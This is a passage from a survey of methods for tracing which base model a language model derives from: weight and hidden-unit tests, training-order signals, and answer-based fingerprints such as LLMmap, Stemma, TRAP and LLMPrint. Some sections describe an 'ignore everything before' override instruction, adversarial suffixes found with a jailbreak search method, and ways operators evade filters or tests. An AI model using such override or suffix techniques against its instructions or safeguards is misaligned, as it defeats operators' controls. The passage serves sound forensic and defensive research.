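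A copier might also retrain parts of the model. To simulate this, Zhu and colleagues replaced Vicuna's feed-forward blocks, one at a time, with randomly initialised blocks twice as wide, and trained each new block to reproduce the old one's outputs. The test still matched these blocks to Llama 2's. The weakest value was about 10⁻²⁶, for a block whose retraining had gone badly. Since the new blocks had inherited no weights, the test can evidently also flag a layer that has only learned to imitate another. That makes evasion harder, but it also means a low value for one layer doesn't prove someone copied its weights.

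Older models such as GPT-2 have no gate weights, so the investigator trains a gated block to imitate the model's own block and tests the imitation instead. The test gave a value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and the earlier GPT model, which OpenAI trained separately.

### Finding which layers a model reused

The more robust test works on single blocks, so an investigator can compare every block in one model with every block in another. Zhu and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1-8B and the two smaller Llama 3.2 models that Meta pruned from it, and counted any p-value below 0.0001 as a match.

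All 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B matched a layer of the larger model, in the same order. The larger model's layers 11, 17, 23 and 29, counting from 1, had no match, so Meta apparently removed every sixth layer starting with the eleventh. Comparing 32 layers with 28 takes 896 tests, which would produce about 0.09 false matches by chance if the values behave like p-values. Meta also reduced the hidden units in each block from 14,336 to 8,192. In the first block, the remaining units came from all over the original block.

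For Llama-3.2-1B, the test matched only 13 of the 16 layers and found no source for layers 12, 13 and 14. The MDIR method described earlier traced these to layers 24, 27 and 30 of the larger model, so a layer that this test fails to match may still be inherited.

Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B was much easier to trace this way than with HuRef, which gave a similarity of only 0.29. Twenty-three of its 24 layers matched layers of Llama-2-7B.

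Zhu and colleagues also applied the exact method to individual matrices, to test models that inherit only some of their weights. In StripedHyena-Nous-7B, the embeddings and the first block's attention query, key and value matrices clearly matched those of Mistral-7B. The gate and up matrices had p-values of 0.52 and 0.72, which give no sign of inheritance.

### The order of the training data

An investigator who can't see a suspect model's weights can look for traces of the order in which the original model's training data was used. This order is normally random because developers shuffle the data. Each training step makes the text used in that step more probable, but later steps adjust the same weights to fit other text, which gradually weakens the earlier effect. A finished model therefore tends to give slightly higher probabilities to examples used late in training than it would if they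 had been used early. Kuditipudi and colleagues call this "palimpsestic" memorization, after parchments on which traces of erased writing remain visible.

According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), early experiments on the Pythia models suggested that the order of training data had no effect on memorization, but later work with better methods found one. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of Pythia's memorization happens very early in training, and that repetition seems to protect a passage from being forgotten. Effects like these weaken the signal but don't create false alarms, because a model from another training run has no connection with this particular order.

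For each of many training examples, the investigator finds the log-probability that the suspect gives to the text. She then calculates the rank correlation between these values and the examples' positions in training. Some texts are simply easier to predict than others, so she can improve the test by subtracting the log-probability from a reference model known to be independent of the training run:

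score = log p(text | suspect) − log p(text | reference)

In this invented example with five texts, values closer to zero mean higher probabilities.

| Position in training | Suspect | Reference model | Score | Rank of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 4 | −2.6 | −2.9 | 0.3 | 5 |
| 5 | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.2 | 4 |

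The suspect's own values, without the reference model, have ranks 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The squared differences from positions 1 to 5 are 4, 1, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 14, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 14) / (5 × 24) = 0.3

Of the 120 possible orders of five texts, 41 have a correlation at least this high, so the p-value is 0.34. With the reference model, only the last two ranks are swapped, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9. Five of the 120 orders have a ρ of at least 0.9, so the p-value is 0.04.

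Real correlations are much weaker, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.16 with 10,000 examples and about 10⁻²³ with a million.

The choice of reference model strongly affects the p-value. In one test of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference. It fell to 0.008 with Llama-3-8B as the reference, and to 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a Pythia model of the same size trained on almost the same data in a different order.

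### How well the training-order test works

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models derived from Pythia and 12 from OLMo, two families whose developers published the training data in training order. They used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens for each Pythia model and between one and five million for each OLMo model. They report p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases, but their tables list seven higher values.

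Four of these seven still had p-values below 0.0001. At a threshold of 0.01, the test missed the other three, which had p-values of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64. All three are 1.4-billion-parameter models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The typical probability they gave to the correct next token had fallen from about 5% to about 1% or less. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that evading the test meant badly damaging the model. But one of the three is a finance model, and a developer who only wants a specialist may not mind if it gets worse at everything else.

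The signal can survive a lot of further training. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the order of the first 70,000 training steps was still detectable after another 70,000, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The order of OLMo-1.7's first pass through its data was still detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, with a p-value below 0.0001, but that test needed 256 million tokens of queries. The signal was weaker in smaller models.

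The test also uncovered a probable labelling error in pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study how training works. According to its documentation, the model trained on a version of the Pythia data without duplicates, but testing against the order of that data gave a p-value of 0.91. Testing against the order of the version with duplicates gave 10⁻⁶⁰, so the model almost certainly trained on that version instead.

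Many APIs return only text, not probabilities. With these, an investigator can give the model the start of a training example and check whether the next token it produces matches the example. Using three million such prompts and one answer to each, Kuditipudi and colleagues got a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B. With four answers to each, the p-value fell to 6 × 10⁻⁷.

A test through OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini API would have cost an estimated $179 at May 2025 prices. It would have taken 56 million one-token requests, which a provider could easily notice or block. The experiments used open models that continue whatever text they receive. The signal might well be weaker in a commercial chatbot that puts a system prompt before every message.

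### Working from text alone

Sometimes an investigator can't query the suspect model and has only text it may have written, such as the posts of a social media account. Such text carries traces of a particular training run. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025, *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*) found that they could tell models apart by their text even when the models had trained on identical data and differed only in details such as the random seed.

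Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways of linking text to a training run. The first uses the fact that models tend to repeat short phrases from their training data, especially from recent examples. The investigator counts how many sequences of up to eight tokens in the suspect text also appear in each batch of training data, then correlates the counts with the order of the batches. The table shows the median p-values for a Pythia model, using the first 100,000 steps of its training data.

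| Further training after those steps | 1.28 million tokens of text | 6.4 million | 19.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.26 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| 30,000 steps | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.044 |
| 43,000 steps | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

According to the paper, several hundred thousand tokens are enough for consistently low p-values, but with 640,000 tokens the median p-value was still 0.30, even for the unmodified model. A more realistic minimum is over a million tokens, about as much text as ten novels. The method therefore needs too much text to judge a single account, but as Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest, it might help a developer estimate how much of a whole platform's text comes from its model.

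The second method needs much less text but much more computing. The developer goes back to a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) and repeats the last part of training several times, each time with the data in a new order. If the suspect text came from the original model, the original should give it a higher probability than the retrained copies do. The score is

z = (log p(text | original) − mean for the copies) / standard deviation for the copies

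With tiny models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens of text were enough for a p-value below 0.001, even when the developer repeated only the last 2% of training. But the test lost its power, even with 32,000 tokens, once someone had fine-tuned the model on as little as 1% as much data as its original training used.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried the method on OLMo 2, whose developers had already repeated the end of training with the data in different orders. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the 7-billion one. These p-values are too low because they treat the standard deviation as known, when it was estimated from only two comparison models. Correcting for this with a t-distribution raises them to about 0.15 and 0.12. A simple ranking wouldn't do better, since the original has a one in three chance of ranking first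 among three models by luck. A developer would need to repeat the end of training many more times before using the method in a dispute.

### Who can run these tests

| Test | What it needs from the original model | What it needs from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units, exact | Weights | Weights with the same architecture and no reshuffling |
| Hidden units, sturdier version | Weights | Weights |
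| Training order, from probabilities | Ordered training data | Token probabilities, or answers to millions of prompts |
| Training order, from repeated phrases | Ordered training data | More than a million tokens of text |
| Training order, from retraining | Ordered training data, a late checkpoint and computing power | A few hundred tokens of text, if nobody has fine-tuned the model much |

Anyone can run the hidden-unit tests on two open-weight models, but not on a model that a company offers only through an API. The training-order tests are most valuable in that case. They require the original model's training data in the order it was used, which few people besides the developer have. Pythia and OLMo are exceptions. Other developers may keep their data private because of copyright claims or competition, even when they release the weights.

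This makes an accusation hard for outsiders to check. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could reveal the order of only part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A court or auditor would also need proof that the developer recorded this order before examining the suspect model. Otherwise, a dishonest accuser could sort the examples by the probabilities the suspect model assigns them and present the result as the training order. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the order when releasing the original model would prevent this without revealing the data.

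### Newer tests with weaker guarantees

A p-value is exact only if the investigator knows how unrelated models behave. SeedPrints, which tests for biases left by a model's random initialization, approximates that behavior using tables of random numbers. Li and colleagues compare the correlations between the two models with those between the tables. In their tests on small models, pairs from different seeds had p-values between 0.035 and 0.94, while trained models compared with their own untrained versions all had p-values below 0.003. The approximation seems reasonable, but Li and colleagues warn against treating a p-value of 10⁻²⁶⁰ as stronger evidence than one of 10⁻²⁰.

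The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* also uses shuffling, but needs only the models' answers. It measures how much each candidate parent's answers differ from the suspect's on many prompts. For each prompt, it then shuffles these differences among the candidates. If shuffling is unlikely to produce a match as close as the closest candidate's, the method moves that candidate to the set of possible parents and repeats the test on the rest. In one experiment with 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 members.

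The shuffling here assumes that all unrelated candidates are equally similar to the suspect, which is much less plausible. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that ten unrelated models agreed with Pythia-1.4B's next tokens between 49% and 65% of the time, while a separately trained Pythia model agreed 80% of the time. With enough prompts, the test could detect such differences and add an unrelated model to the set. The method's guarantee covers only the risk of leaving out a true parent, and it holds only as the number of prompts grows very large. It doesn't limit the chance of a false accusation when the true parent isn't among the candidates.

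*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) uses exact ranking to test whether a reseller's service is running the model it advertises. Its test, called LINEUP, sends the same conversation to the official model several times and checks how the reseller's reply ranks among the official ones. If the reseller is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so with 99 official replies it has a one in a hundred chance of looking the least like the advertised model. The official replies must continue the same conversation as the reseller's, because a model's earlier messages affect what it writes next, and using replies from a fresh conversation can produce false alarms. The reseller must also use the same sampling settings and reasoning effort as the auditor, so an honest reseller with a different temperature could fail the test.

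## Identifying a model from its answers

An investigator without access to the suspect model's weights or the original training data can still compare its answers with those of a possible parent model. This comparison is useful because fine-tuning usually leaves much of the parent's behaviour unchanged.

### The first attempt

Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic attempt to match fine-tuned models to their base models in *Matching Pairs*. They took ten base models, including GPT-2, BLOOM and the code model CodeGen, and one fine-tuned version of each. For every base model, they trained a classifier to tell its answers from those of the other nine. They then ran the classifiers on each fine-tuned model's answers to a set of prompts and chose the base model whose classifier gave the most positive results.

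The best version matched eight of the ten models to the correct base model, where guessing would match about one. Simpler methods did worse. Choosing the base model that most often gave identical answers matched five, as did a set of hand-written rules that had won an earlier public contest. Choosing the base model that assigned the answers the highest probability matched only one, partly because models tend to assign high probability to repetitive text regardless of its source.

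More prompts didn't reliably help. Classifiers trained only on prompts from a large text collection matched three of ten models with 150 prompts, six with 2,000 and four with 10,000. With so few models, some of this variation is probably luck. The best version was trained first on these prompts and then on prompts chosen to bring out peculiarities in each base model's training data.

Foley and colleagues also found that the kind of fine-tuning data mattered more than the length of the fine-tuning. A multilingual model became much harder to recognise after fine-tuning on Tajik, a language missing from its original training data.

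The ten base models were small and unusually varied, which made them easier to tell apart than today's general-purpose chatbots. The true base model was also always one of the ten.

### Model provenance testing

Nikolić and colleagues replaced the trained classifiers with a count and a standard statistical test. Their method, model provenance testing, checks whether the suspect agrees with its suspected parent more than with any control model. It has five steps:

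1. Collect prompts at random from a large pool. Nikolić and colleagues had five chatbots write unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate".
2. Give the same prompts to the suspect, the suspected parent and the control models, and record the first token each one produces at temperature zero. If the service uses a higher temperature, repeat each prompt and take the most frequent token.
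3. Calculate the share of prompts on which the suspect's token matches the parent's, and the same share for each control.
4. Use a z-test to check whether the parent's share is higher than each control's by more than the random choice of prompts would explain.
5. Adjust for the number of comparisons with the Holm-Bonferroni method, and call the suspect derived only if the parent beats every control.

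If the suspect agrees with the parent on a share a of the prompts and with a control on a share b, the usual formula for the z-test is

z = (a − b) / √(2m(1 − m) / T)

where m is the average of a and b, and T is the number of prompts. Suppose that, on 1,000 prompts, a suspect agrees with its suspected parent 52% of the time and with the closest control 41% of the time. Then m is 0.465 and

z = 0.11 / √(2 × 0.465 × 0.535 / 1,000) = 4.9

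A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in two million tries. If the closest control had matched on 49% of the prompts instead, z would be 1.3 and the p-value 0.09, so the suspect would not count as derived under this test.

The Holm-Bonferroni method is necessary because each extra comparison makes a lucky result more likely. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.05/10, or 0.005, the next no higher than 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. In the example, even the largest p-value, which comes from the closest control, is far below 0.005, so the parent beats all ten.

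An investigator with no particular parent in mind can rank all the candidates and controls by agreement with the suspect. If a control ranks first, the test ends without identifying a parent. Otherwise, the investigator compares the top candidate with all the other models in the same way.

A low p-value here is weaker evidence of descent than it is in the tests based on hidden units. It shows that the gap in agreement would probably appear again with new prompts, but not that descent caused it.

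### How often the provenance test is right

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections of models from Hugging Face. The first had ten base models of 1 to 4 billion weights and ten fine-tunes of each. The second had 57 smaller base models, 383 models derived from them, and 148 models with no known relatives in the collection. In both collections, every base model served as a candidate and as a control for the others.

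In the table, precision is the share of the test's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test identifies.

| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

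With 3,000 prompts, precision was between 90% and 95% and recall between 80% and 90%. Extra prompts help the test find weaker resemblances. Many of these come from descent, so finding them raises recall, but some come from similar training and lower precision. Beyond a certain point, more prompts can't help much. Even with 3,000, the true parent was the closest match for only 93% of the derived models in the first collection and 89% in the second.

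Precision may be lower in a real search than these figures suggest, because derived models are probably rarer there. Every suspect in the first collection had a parent on the list, as did most in the second. But some apparent errors in the second collection may be labeling mistakes, since Nikolić and colleagues inferred some family relationships from model names, descriptions or similar weights.

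When the investigator named one suspected parent in advance, precision rose to nearly 100%. But this was an easy test, because the wrong parents were chosen at random. Someone making a real accusation would probably name a model that already looked similar.

### Choosing the control models

When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to about 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second. The second collection was more varied, with models for fields such as medicine and programming, so four random controls were unlikely to include a suitable one.

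Suppose the suspect and the suspected parent in the earlier example are both programming models, trained separately. They might agree on 52% of prompts because both have learned to write code, while general-purpose controls agree with the suspect on only 41%. The test would then wrongly classify the suspect as derived from the suspected parent. Adding a control that was an unrelated programming model and agreed with the suspect on 53% of prompts would have prevented the mistake.

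The test can also miss a real case of descent if one of the controls, unknown to the investigator, descends from the suspected parent. That control may agree with the suspect almost as often as the parent does. The investigator therefore needs controls that do the same job as the suspected parent but have a different origin, which she can't always be sure of.

Unrelated models can agree on many prompts. In the second collection, two base models typically agreed on 33% of prompts, but GPT-2 Large and NVIDIA's Megatron-GPT2 agreed on 64%. Nikolić and colleagues reduced this overlap by drawing 64 random prompts for each one they needed and keeping the one that best separated the known models. Agreement between GPT-2 Large and Megatron-GPT2 fell to 15%, and 500 prompts chosen this way worked about as well as 3,000 random ones. However, the chosen prompts are not an independent random sample,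 so the z-test's guarantee no longer holds.

A chat model's formatting can also hide its origin. Chat software usually wraps the user's message in special markers and often adds a default system prompt. A base model given half a sentence will continue it, but a chat model may reply to the user instead, which makes its first token different even if the two models are closely related.

Three Oxford researchers measured this effect in *STEMMA* (July 2026). They ranked pairs of models by first-token agreement alone, without controls. The AUC was 0.988 when every model received the bare prompt, but 0.556, little better than chance, when chat models received their usual formatting. Even when the possible parent was a chat model, the AUC was only 0.722. An investigator who can't send bare text to a service should therefore be cautious about treating low agreement as evidence that two models are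 unrelated.

### LLMmap: recognising a model from eight answers

Longer replies can reveal much more about a model than first tokens do. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) trained a classifier on them to help security testers identify exactly which model a product runs, since someone who knows the model can design attacks for it. It did not aim to find the model's parent.

A useful prompt for this purpose makes different models answer differently, but makes the same model answer consistently whatever the system prompt or temperature. Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 promising prompts and searched for a combination that worked well together, ending with eight. They drew on several kinds of prompt:

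- Questions about the model itself, such as who created it or when its training data ends. The answers don't have to be true. Phi-3-mini said it was GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium named itself correctly, so the question helped tell them apart.
- Harmful requests, because models refuse them in different words.
- Questions with a moral or political side, such as whether climate change is real, which tend to get a consistent answer under any system prompt.
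- Garbled prompts or prompts in several languages, because models differ in how they make sense of them.

Adding an instruction to ignore everything that came before helped for some questions. It raised accuracy by 4% for a question about the model's creator, probably by weakening the effect of the system prompt.

An existing embedding model turns each prompt and answer into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. A small neural network then combines the lists from eight prompt-answer pairs and predicts which model wrote the answers. To train the network, Pasquini and colleagues simulated 75 products built on each of 42 models, with different system prompts, temperatures and sometimes retrieved documents or instructions to reason step by step. They tested it on products with settings not used in training.

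| What LLMmap knows about the model | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| It trained on the model and chooses from a fixed list | 95% |
| It trained on the model and compares the answers with a database | 91% |
| It has the model in its database but didn't train on it | 81% |

In the easiest case, three prompts were enough for 90% accuracy. The last row matters most in practice because developers keep releasing new models, and users can add them to the database without retraining the network. If a model isn't in the database, a separate classifier can detect this with about 82% accuracy.

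LLMmap was least accurate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%. It mostly confused this model with fine-tuned versions of it, such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B. Such errors get the exact version wrong but are still useful clues to the parent model.

However, the database version of LLMmap learns to give different models different signatures, even when one is a fine-tune of the other, which makes a model's parent harder to recognise. This probably helps explain LLMmap's poor results in *Beyond QA Matching*, which used it to look for the parents of 22 suspect models. LLMmap ranked the right parent in the top three for 11 of them and first for 5, while REEF ranked it first for 15.

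An operator can also make LLMmap less accurate. Pasquini and colleagues simulated an operator who scanned replies for company names and typical refusals, and replaced any match with a reply from a randomly chosen model. This cut accuracy by more than half. But an investigator who avoided prompts that draw out those replies could get results comparable to the original ones. Enough ordinary requests, such as summarising a paragraph, also identified models well, and an operator can't block those without making the product useless.

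### Stemma: inheriting the same mistakes

Two related models may phrase an answer differently but still make the same choice, so the Oxford team built its own method, Stemma, around multiple-choice questions. The team calls the set of all possible questions for which a model picks a given option a decision region. Fine-tuning moves the boundaries between these regions, but a derived model should still pick the same option as its parent on many questions.

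Correct answers are poor evidence, since any two capable models will share them. Stemma looks for questions that the parent gets wrong in an unusual way. Suppose the parent is asked which planet has the shortest day and picks Saturn instead of Jupiter. Stemma shows it the question four times, rotating the options so that Saturn appears once under each letter. If the parent chooses Saturn every time, it isn't just favouring a particular letter.

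From 3,000 questions in the MMLU exam, Stemma keeps those that meet three conditions:

- The parent chooses the same wrong option in more than half of the four orders.
- On average, the parent gives that option at least as high a probability as any other.
- An unrelated model, Phi-3.5-mini, chooses it less than half the time.

It then ranks the remaining questions and keeps the top 40, favouring those where the parent is most confident and the unrelated model least often makes the same mistake. Building this list requires the parent's token probabilities, but testing the suspect requires only its text answers.

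The suspect answers all 40 questions in all four orders, which makes 160 answers. Its score is the share of those answers that match the parent's mistakes. A suspect that matches 120 of the mistakes scores 0.75, while one that picks options at random should score about 0.25. Replies with no clear choice count as mismatches.

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B chose the same option as its instruction-tuned version on 32 of 40 random questions, and the same option as the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B on 21. On 40 questions chosen by Stemma, it matched the instruction-tuned version on 39 and Qwen3-1.7B on ten. Random guessing would produce about ten matches, so Stemma's questions removed almost all of the agreement beyond chance between the unrelated models.

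The full test, like the TrFP test, used 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs from seven groups of models. Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The team also measured how much the choice of questions contributed:

| Questions used | AUC | Related pairs caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 random questions | 0.751 | 14% |
| 40 random questions that the parent gets wrong | 0.844 | 44% |
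| 40 random questions that pass all the conditions | 0.948 | 67% |
| The 40 highest-ranked questions | 0.967 | 88% |

Stemma also remained accurate under changes that don't alter the weights. The team ran the instruction-tuned model in each group in 11 new set-ups, including a long safety prompt, an instruction to act as Stephen Hawking, retrieved passages and different temperatures. The AUC across these systems was 0.995. A new persona may change how a model writes, but it apparently has much less effect on which option the model chooses.

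A 1% false-alarm rate allows six false alarms among the 672 unrelated pairs and, as with TrFP, these pairs are less varied than one would expect from their number. The team also chose the threshold using the same scores it was evaluating. An investigator has to choose a threshold before she knows which models are related, so she might make more mistakes.

A suspect model must also answer multiple-choice questions well enough for its choices to be stable, so the method doesn't work on some weak or highly specialised models. Because MMLU is public, someone hiding a copied model could train it to answer such questions differently. The team suggests drawing the questions from several sources or writing them privately.

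### ZeroPrint: how an answer changes with the prompt

ZeroPrint, another method from 2026, measures how much a model's answer changes when a few words in the prompt change. To run it, according to *STEMMA*, the Oxford team shortened two programming tasks to 20 words each and made four variants of each by replacing three words with similar ones. They gave the model each of the ten resulting prompts 20 times and converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

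ZeroPrint then estimates how strongly each change in the prompt's meaning affects the answer's meaning. These estimates approximate the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The score is the correlation between two models' tables.

Comparing changes should remove some features that many models' answers share, much as AttnDiff does with attention. But ZeroPrint had an AUC of only 0.617 in the Oxford test, and 0.807 when all the models received bare prompts. Two short programming tasks may be too small a sample of a model's behaviour, and they might suit programming models better than others.

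### TRAP: making one model say a chosen number

An investigator who has the parent's weights can construct prompts that separate it from other models, rather than searching for them. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) asked models for a random number and added a string of odd-looking tokens that made one model answer with a number chosen in advance, such as 314. The string should not steer other models to that number.

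Asking a model for a random number isn't enough to identify it. Llama-2-13B-chat always gave 4529 with its default system prompt, but 4289, 8273, 4567 or 2341 with other prompts. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B all gave 1234 every time, so the answer didn't distinguish them.

TRAP finds its string with greedy coordinate gradient, a search method that other researchers developed to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. The search starts with arbitrary tokens. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make the chosen answer more probable, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The search requires the original model's weights, but testing the suspect model requires only its text answers.

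At first, the search often put all or part of the answer in the prompt. The strings contained "314" itself, part of the number in words, fragments of Roman numerals or the French "quatorze". Any model might copy such a hint, so Gubri and colleagues banned digits and number words from the strings.

The TRAP paper reports that its method recognised the original model more than 95% of the time after a single prompt, with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. The false-alarm rate is plausible, since a model choosing evenly among 1,000 numbers would pick the expected one 0.1% of the time. TRAP searches for a suitable prompt and leaves the model unchanged, so it also works for models that are already public, unlike identifiers that a developer has to train into a model before release.

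TRAP was designed to recognise one specific model, even after minor changes. ProFLingo, also from 2024, extended the idea to derived models by checking whether they still give the answers that the constructed prompts elicit from the original. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024) describes ProFLingo as well suited to protecting intellectual property because it needs no changes to the model.

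### LLMPrint: hundreds of small preferences

A fine-tuned model may no longer produce one exact number. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, therefore spread the evidence over 300 prompts, each of which tests a preference between two words. Their method, LLMPrint, works as follows:

1. Choose 300 pairs of words of the same kind, such as "cat" and "dog", each a single token.
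2. For each pair, start with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and 20 filler tokens. Replace the filler using the same search method as TRAP, until the base model is nearly undecided between the two words and unlikely to choose any other.
3. Record which word in each pair the base model prefers.
4. Find the suspect's preferences for the same prompts and calculate the share that match.
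5. Call the suspect derived if this share exceeds a threshold based on 13 unrelated models. The threshold is their average plus 1.64 standard deviations.

The search tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

−log σ(d) + 0.5|d| + max(0, S − z)

Here z is the raw score of the first word, d is its lead over the second, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), and S is the combined score of all tokens except these two words. The first two terms add up to 0.69 when the words are tied, 0.81 when the first leads by 1, and 1.81 when the second leads by 1, so they favour a tie. The last term is zero only when the first word is at least as probable as all the tokens in S combined. A successful prompt therefore gives each of the two words a probability of about a third or more.

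### Why a constructed prompt recognises descendants

There are so many possible strings of 20 tokens that the search can usually find one with the desired effect on a particular model. The string has no ordinary meaning, so normal training gives unrelated models no reason to respond to it in the same way. A descendant, however, starts with the weights used to find the string. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains nothing like these strings, which probably helps the response survive.

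A prompt is more specific to one model when the model gives two words nearly equal probability, because small details of the weights then determine which word is more likely. Such slight preferences are also easy to reverse, and fine-tuning or quantization will reverse some of them. LLMPrint can tolerate this because it uses many prompts.

If each match between an unrelated model and the base model on the 300 preferences were a coin toss, the average score would be 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or 2.9 percentage points, and the threshold would be about 55%. A descendant could reverse 40% of the preferences and still pass with a score of 60%. Real models don't behave exactly like coin tosses, so Hu and colleagues measured the average and spread on unrelated models.

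### LLMPrint's results

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five base models and about 700 fine-tuned or quantized versions of them. The table shows the results when the investigator could see only the models' text output.

| Base model | Fine-tuned versions recognised | Quantized copies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 89% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 81% |
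| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 96% | 89% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 87% | 90% |

The false-alarm rate was no higher than 1.5% for any base model. When the suspect model's token probabilities were available, LLMPrint recognised between 90% and 97% of fine-tuned versions and between 88% and 96% of quantized copies, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.6%. In a test on Llama-3-8B, using probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens worked nearly as well.

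The test of LLMPrint used five base models, and the unrelated suspects for each one were all versions of the other four. It therefore doesn't show how often LLMPrint would confuse separately trained models that were more alike, such as successive generations from one company.

Hu and colleagues attribute most of the misses to damage to the suspect model. This is plausible for Mistral, since the fine-tuned versions that LLMPrint missed had lost about 20 percentage points on MMLU. It is less convincing for the others. The DeepSeek model had lost only about five points, and the paper doesn't include the corresponding losses for the versions LLMPrint recognised.

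The same paper retested TRAP with Llama-3-8B as the original model. TRAP recognised 60% of fine-tuned versions but also flagged 50% of unrelated fine-tuned models. Random three-digit answers would match far less often, so the two papers may have counted matches differently. The retest is still a reason not to apply TRAP's original error rates to fine-tuned descendants.

### What the search costs

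Building an LLMPrint fingerprint takes 300 searches of 1,000 steps each, and every new base model needs its own fingerprint. The Oxford team estimated that using the full method in its experiments on 14 possible parents would take more than 240 days on one graphics processor, so it ran a smaller version with 100 word pairs and 200 steps per search. That version had an AUC of only 0.516, but it was scaled down too far to be a fair test of the original.

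Stemma took about four and a half minutes to choose its questions for one parent model and 38 seconds to check a suspect model. LLMmap needs only eight answers, but someone has to train its classifier first.

The number of requests can also be a problem. To find a suspect model's preferences from text alone, LLMPrint repeats each of its 300 prompts 100 times, for a total of 30,000 one-word requests. With token probabilities, it needs only 300. More repetition isn't always better. When Hu and colleagues doubled the repeats to 200 in a test on Llama-3-8B, the false-alarm rate rose to 9.3%.

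### Why odd-looking prompts are fragile in a product

A filter meant to stop attacks may block a prompt that ends in 20 unrelated tokens, because the prompt doesn't look like anything a customer would write. Hu and colleagues tested two such filters on the prompts for Llama-3-8B. DataSentinel, which looks for attempts to override a model's instructions, blocked 5% of them, and a filter that rejects improbable text blocked 19%. The remaining prompts were enough to recognise at least 92% of fine-tuned versions.

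However, Hu and colleagues set that second filter to let through 99.9% of ordinary exam questions, and a stricter one would probably block more of the test prompts. An operator who recognised the test could undermine it more by sending those prompts to a different model and using the copied one for everyone else.

A constructed prompt can fail even if the product has no filter, because the search chooses each token for its effect in one exact context. A system prompt, a retrieved document or spelling correction changes that context. Hu and colleagues varied the suspects' weights but didn't test different system prompts. An investigator can make a prompt more robust by running the search with several system prompts at once, but this takes more computation and she still has to guess what the operator might have added.

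## Working out which modifications were made

An investigator who has identified the base model can compare the deployed model with it to look for changes. She can learn the most about the kind of modification from the weights, and can also learn the subject of the fine-tuning from activations. If she only has the model's answers, she can often tell that something has changed, but it's much harder to tell what.

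### Subtracting the base from the derived model

With both sets of weights, the investigator subtracts each matrix in the base model from the matching matrix in the derived model:

Δ = W′ − W

This only works if the weights are still in the same order as the base model's. If someone has rearranged them, the investigator first has to recover the rearrangement, for example with MDIR.

The parts of the model where Δ is zero can help show which modification was made. For example, an adapter attached only to the attention matrices leaves every feed-forward matrix unchanged. Where the weights did change, the ratio ‖Δ‖ / ‖W‖ shows which layers changed most in relative terms.

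The share of unchanged weights is a clue to the type of training. If 70% of the 16-bit values are identical to the base model's, reinforcement learning is a more likely explanation than supervised fine-tuning, though supervised fine-tuning with a very low learning rate might leave a similar share unchanged.

Weights that are zero in the derived model but nonzero in the base are a sign of pruning. If they were the base model's smallest weights, the developer probably pruned by magnitude. Otherwise, the developer may have used a method such as Wanda.

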